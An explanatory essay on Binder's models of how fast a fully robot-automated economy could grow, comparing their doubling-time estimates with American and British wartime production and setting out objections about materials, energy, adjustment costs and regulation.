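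All these results assume that factories keep using 2017 methods. In later work, Binder lets the methods change without new technology and estimates that the economy could then double every four to eight months. Companies would no longer need offices or driver's cabs, and the average plant could come closer to matching the best. Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. For similar reasons, some American war plants had buildings meant to last only a few years.

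Cheap robot labour would make some older production methods attractive again, because they used more workers and less machinery. Binder calculates that, if labour were free, the American economy could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast with its 1947 methods as with its 2017 methods.

The four-to-eight-month estimate is much less certain than the 14-month one. Binder's most ambitious figures for cheaper equipment rely on engineering estimates by Claude, an AI model, not measurements. Delays also reduce the benefit of more productive methods. In the lag equation, doubling a from 0.79 to 1.58 with a half-year delay raises g only from 0.59 to 0.97.

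### Getting there from today's economy

The economy in these calculations already has its robots and the right mix of industries. Binder uses a second simple model to estimate how long it would take to build one. Investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, into a new automated sector. The sector starts with no capital and reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows as follows:

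dK/dt = gK + fY

After t years it has:

K = (fY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If producing one unit of output a year takes k units of capital, the new sector matches the existing economy when K = kY. Total output has then doubled, after a time of:

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gk/f)

If g is 0.59, k is 3 and investors contribute 13 per cent of output, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, then t is (1 ÷ 0.59) × ln(1 + 0.59 × 3 ÷ 0.13), or about four and a half years. Reducing the contribution 130-fold, to 0.1 per cent, adds only about eight years, bringing t to about 13 years, because most of the capital comes from the automated sector's own growth.

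This formula assumes that money can buy the right machines from the start. Binder's more detailed transition model drops that assumption. It divides the economy into 71 sectors and finds the fastest route to the maximum-growth mix while keeping consumption at its present level. The next table compares its results with American output in the Second World War.

| Sector | Time for output to double in Binder's model | American output, Second World War |
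|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Months | Machine tools doubled every 12 months, 1939–42 |
| Metals | Months | Steel grew 70 per cent in five years |
| Electricity | 2.4 years without delays, 5.6 years with a one-year delay | Grew 78 per cent in five years, a doubling time of six years |

Binder's central estimate is that electricity doubles in about four years and doubles again two years later. Electricity grows slowest because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital for each unit of output.

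The machinery forecast is plausible by wartime standards, at least for output. But machine tools are only one kind of machinery, and the number of them in use in American metalworking took six and a half years to double. The electricity forecast is further from the wartime record than it looks, because wartime power companies got most of their extra output from existing generators. At the rate they were adding capacity, it would have taken 15 years to double.

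The clearest difference between the wartime record and the models is in metals. American steel output grew slowly once the mills had used up their spare capacity. Binder's figure of months for doubling output comes from the version of the model in which new plants start work immediately. Metals are now only 0.6 per cent of American output, so the rest of the economy could invest far more in them relative to their size. Even so, doubling output within months would require much faster construction than steelmakers managed in either world war.

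The model's robot population passes 20 million after about four years, which Binder considers broadly consistent with Epoch AI's robot forecast.

### Which wartime limits would remain

Robots would remove the shortage of workers. They would also remove training delays like those at Warner & Swasey in 1950, because a skill learned by one robot could be copied to others. Robots could have worked the night shifts that British tool builders could not staff in 1916.

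AI might also reduce the shortage of managers, which was one of the main limits on American aircraft production. But concrete would still need time to set, and the machines that make special machinery would still have to be built first. American aircraft assembly plants took 31 months on average to reach full production. Most factories now take one to two years to build. Binder thinks round-the-clock robot crews could usually finish them in three to six months, and points to Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build.

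Longer delays alone would not bring growth down to wartime rates. If buildings took an average of two years to become productive and equipment took half a year, Binder's growth rate before extra mining and energy costs would be 0.46 per year, a doubling time of 18 months. American manufacturing capital grew far more slowly, mainly because most output went to the war and to civilian consumption. No wartime government tried to reinvest everything in machines that make machines, so wartime capital growth does not establish whether any economy could reach Binder's rates.

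Materials are a more lasting constraint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises growth models in which output rises in proportion to capital. Binder's model rests on a similar assumption, that doubling every input doubles output. That assumption could fail if some input, such as land or oil, is hard to increase.

Binder estimates that ores would last through several doublings, although mines would need more capital as deposits got worse. He thinks oil would run short much sooner, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels entirely would reduce the emergency growth rate from 0.79 per year to 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. Those rates imply doubling times of about 17 and 18 months, not counting construction delays.

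The solar estimate allows for four hours of battery storage. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that this is not enough and that batteries can be expensive, so an economy running mainly on solar power would probably grow more slowly than he calculated.

### Objections to the fast estimates

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

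This reply assumes that tasks take similar amounts of labour and that people can move between them easily. If the remaining task were skilled toolmaking, a country could have millions of available workers and still be short of toolmakers, as Britain was in 1915. A 20-fold expansion is also just a little over four doublings, so an economy doubling every 14 months would reach the limit in about five years.

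Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if work on automated tasks became practically unlimited but people still had to do the remaining tasks. If people do 10 per cent of tasks and all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, their formula allows a 100-fold rise under plausible assumptions. They warn that nobody has good evidence on what share of tasks people would still do, and that the increase might be spread over too many years to count as explosive growth.

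Adjustment costs are harder to dismiss. Building a factory faster usually costs more, and the extra cost can rise steeply with speed, as it did for the lathes that the government ordered from Fisher Body in 1951. Binder's model includes delays, but in it prices do not rise when an industry expands faster than its suppliers can manage. Erdil and Besiroglu find that spreading the effects of investment over several years reduces growth only slightly in their model, but this result does not cover investment that becomes more expensive or goes to the wrong plants.

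Binder's transition model also assumes an ideal planner who knows what every sector needs and never orders the wrong machine. The feasibility dispute of 1942 shows how far short real planners can fall. Binder expects prices to replace much of this planning, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers and idle factories return to use. Prices might work better than the priority ratings of 1942, but companies would still have to guess how many robots their competitors were about to build, and a wrong guess could leave expensive plants idle for lack of parts. His transition times are therefore best read as the fastest the model allows.

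People would also want to consume more as the economy grew. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that growth of 30 per cent a year would mean massive increases in consumption. Binder forecasts physical output rather than gross domestic product, and much of that output would be machinery. He also thinks demand could keep growing for a long time, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

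Binder calculates that if the automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of consumer goods. In his transition model, an economy that saves half its output and has half-year construction delays takes 4.3 years to double its electricity output. That savings rate looks less extreme beside American war spending, which was 42 per cent of national product by 1943. But Americans accepted that level of spending for only a few years, during a war they wanted to win.

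Regulation could delay robots or keep them out of some kinds of work. Binder argues that a lasting ban would need nearly every country to take part, because any country that allowed robots would soon become much richer. He makes a similar argument about competition in an interview, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They compare it to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They note that Britain banned the export of much of its industrial machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, yet machines, blueprints and skilled workers still got out. These examples suggest that a technology is hard to contain, but they are weaker evidence of how fast a country would build once it had the technology. A government could permit robots and still take years to approve mines and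 power lines. The wartime governments that built quickly had removed many of the usual obstacles.

Even if Binder's growth rates are right, an economy must become fully automated before it can reach them. Grilo (2026), sharing the interview in the post *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century, and advise against much confidence in that estimate. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.
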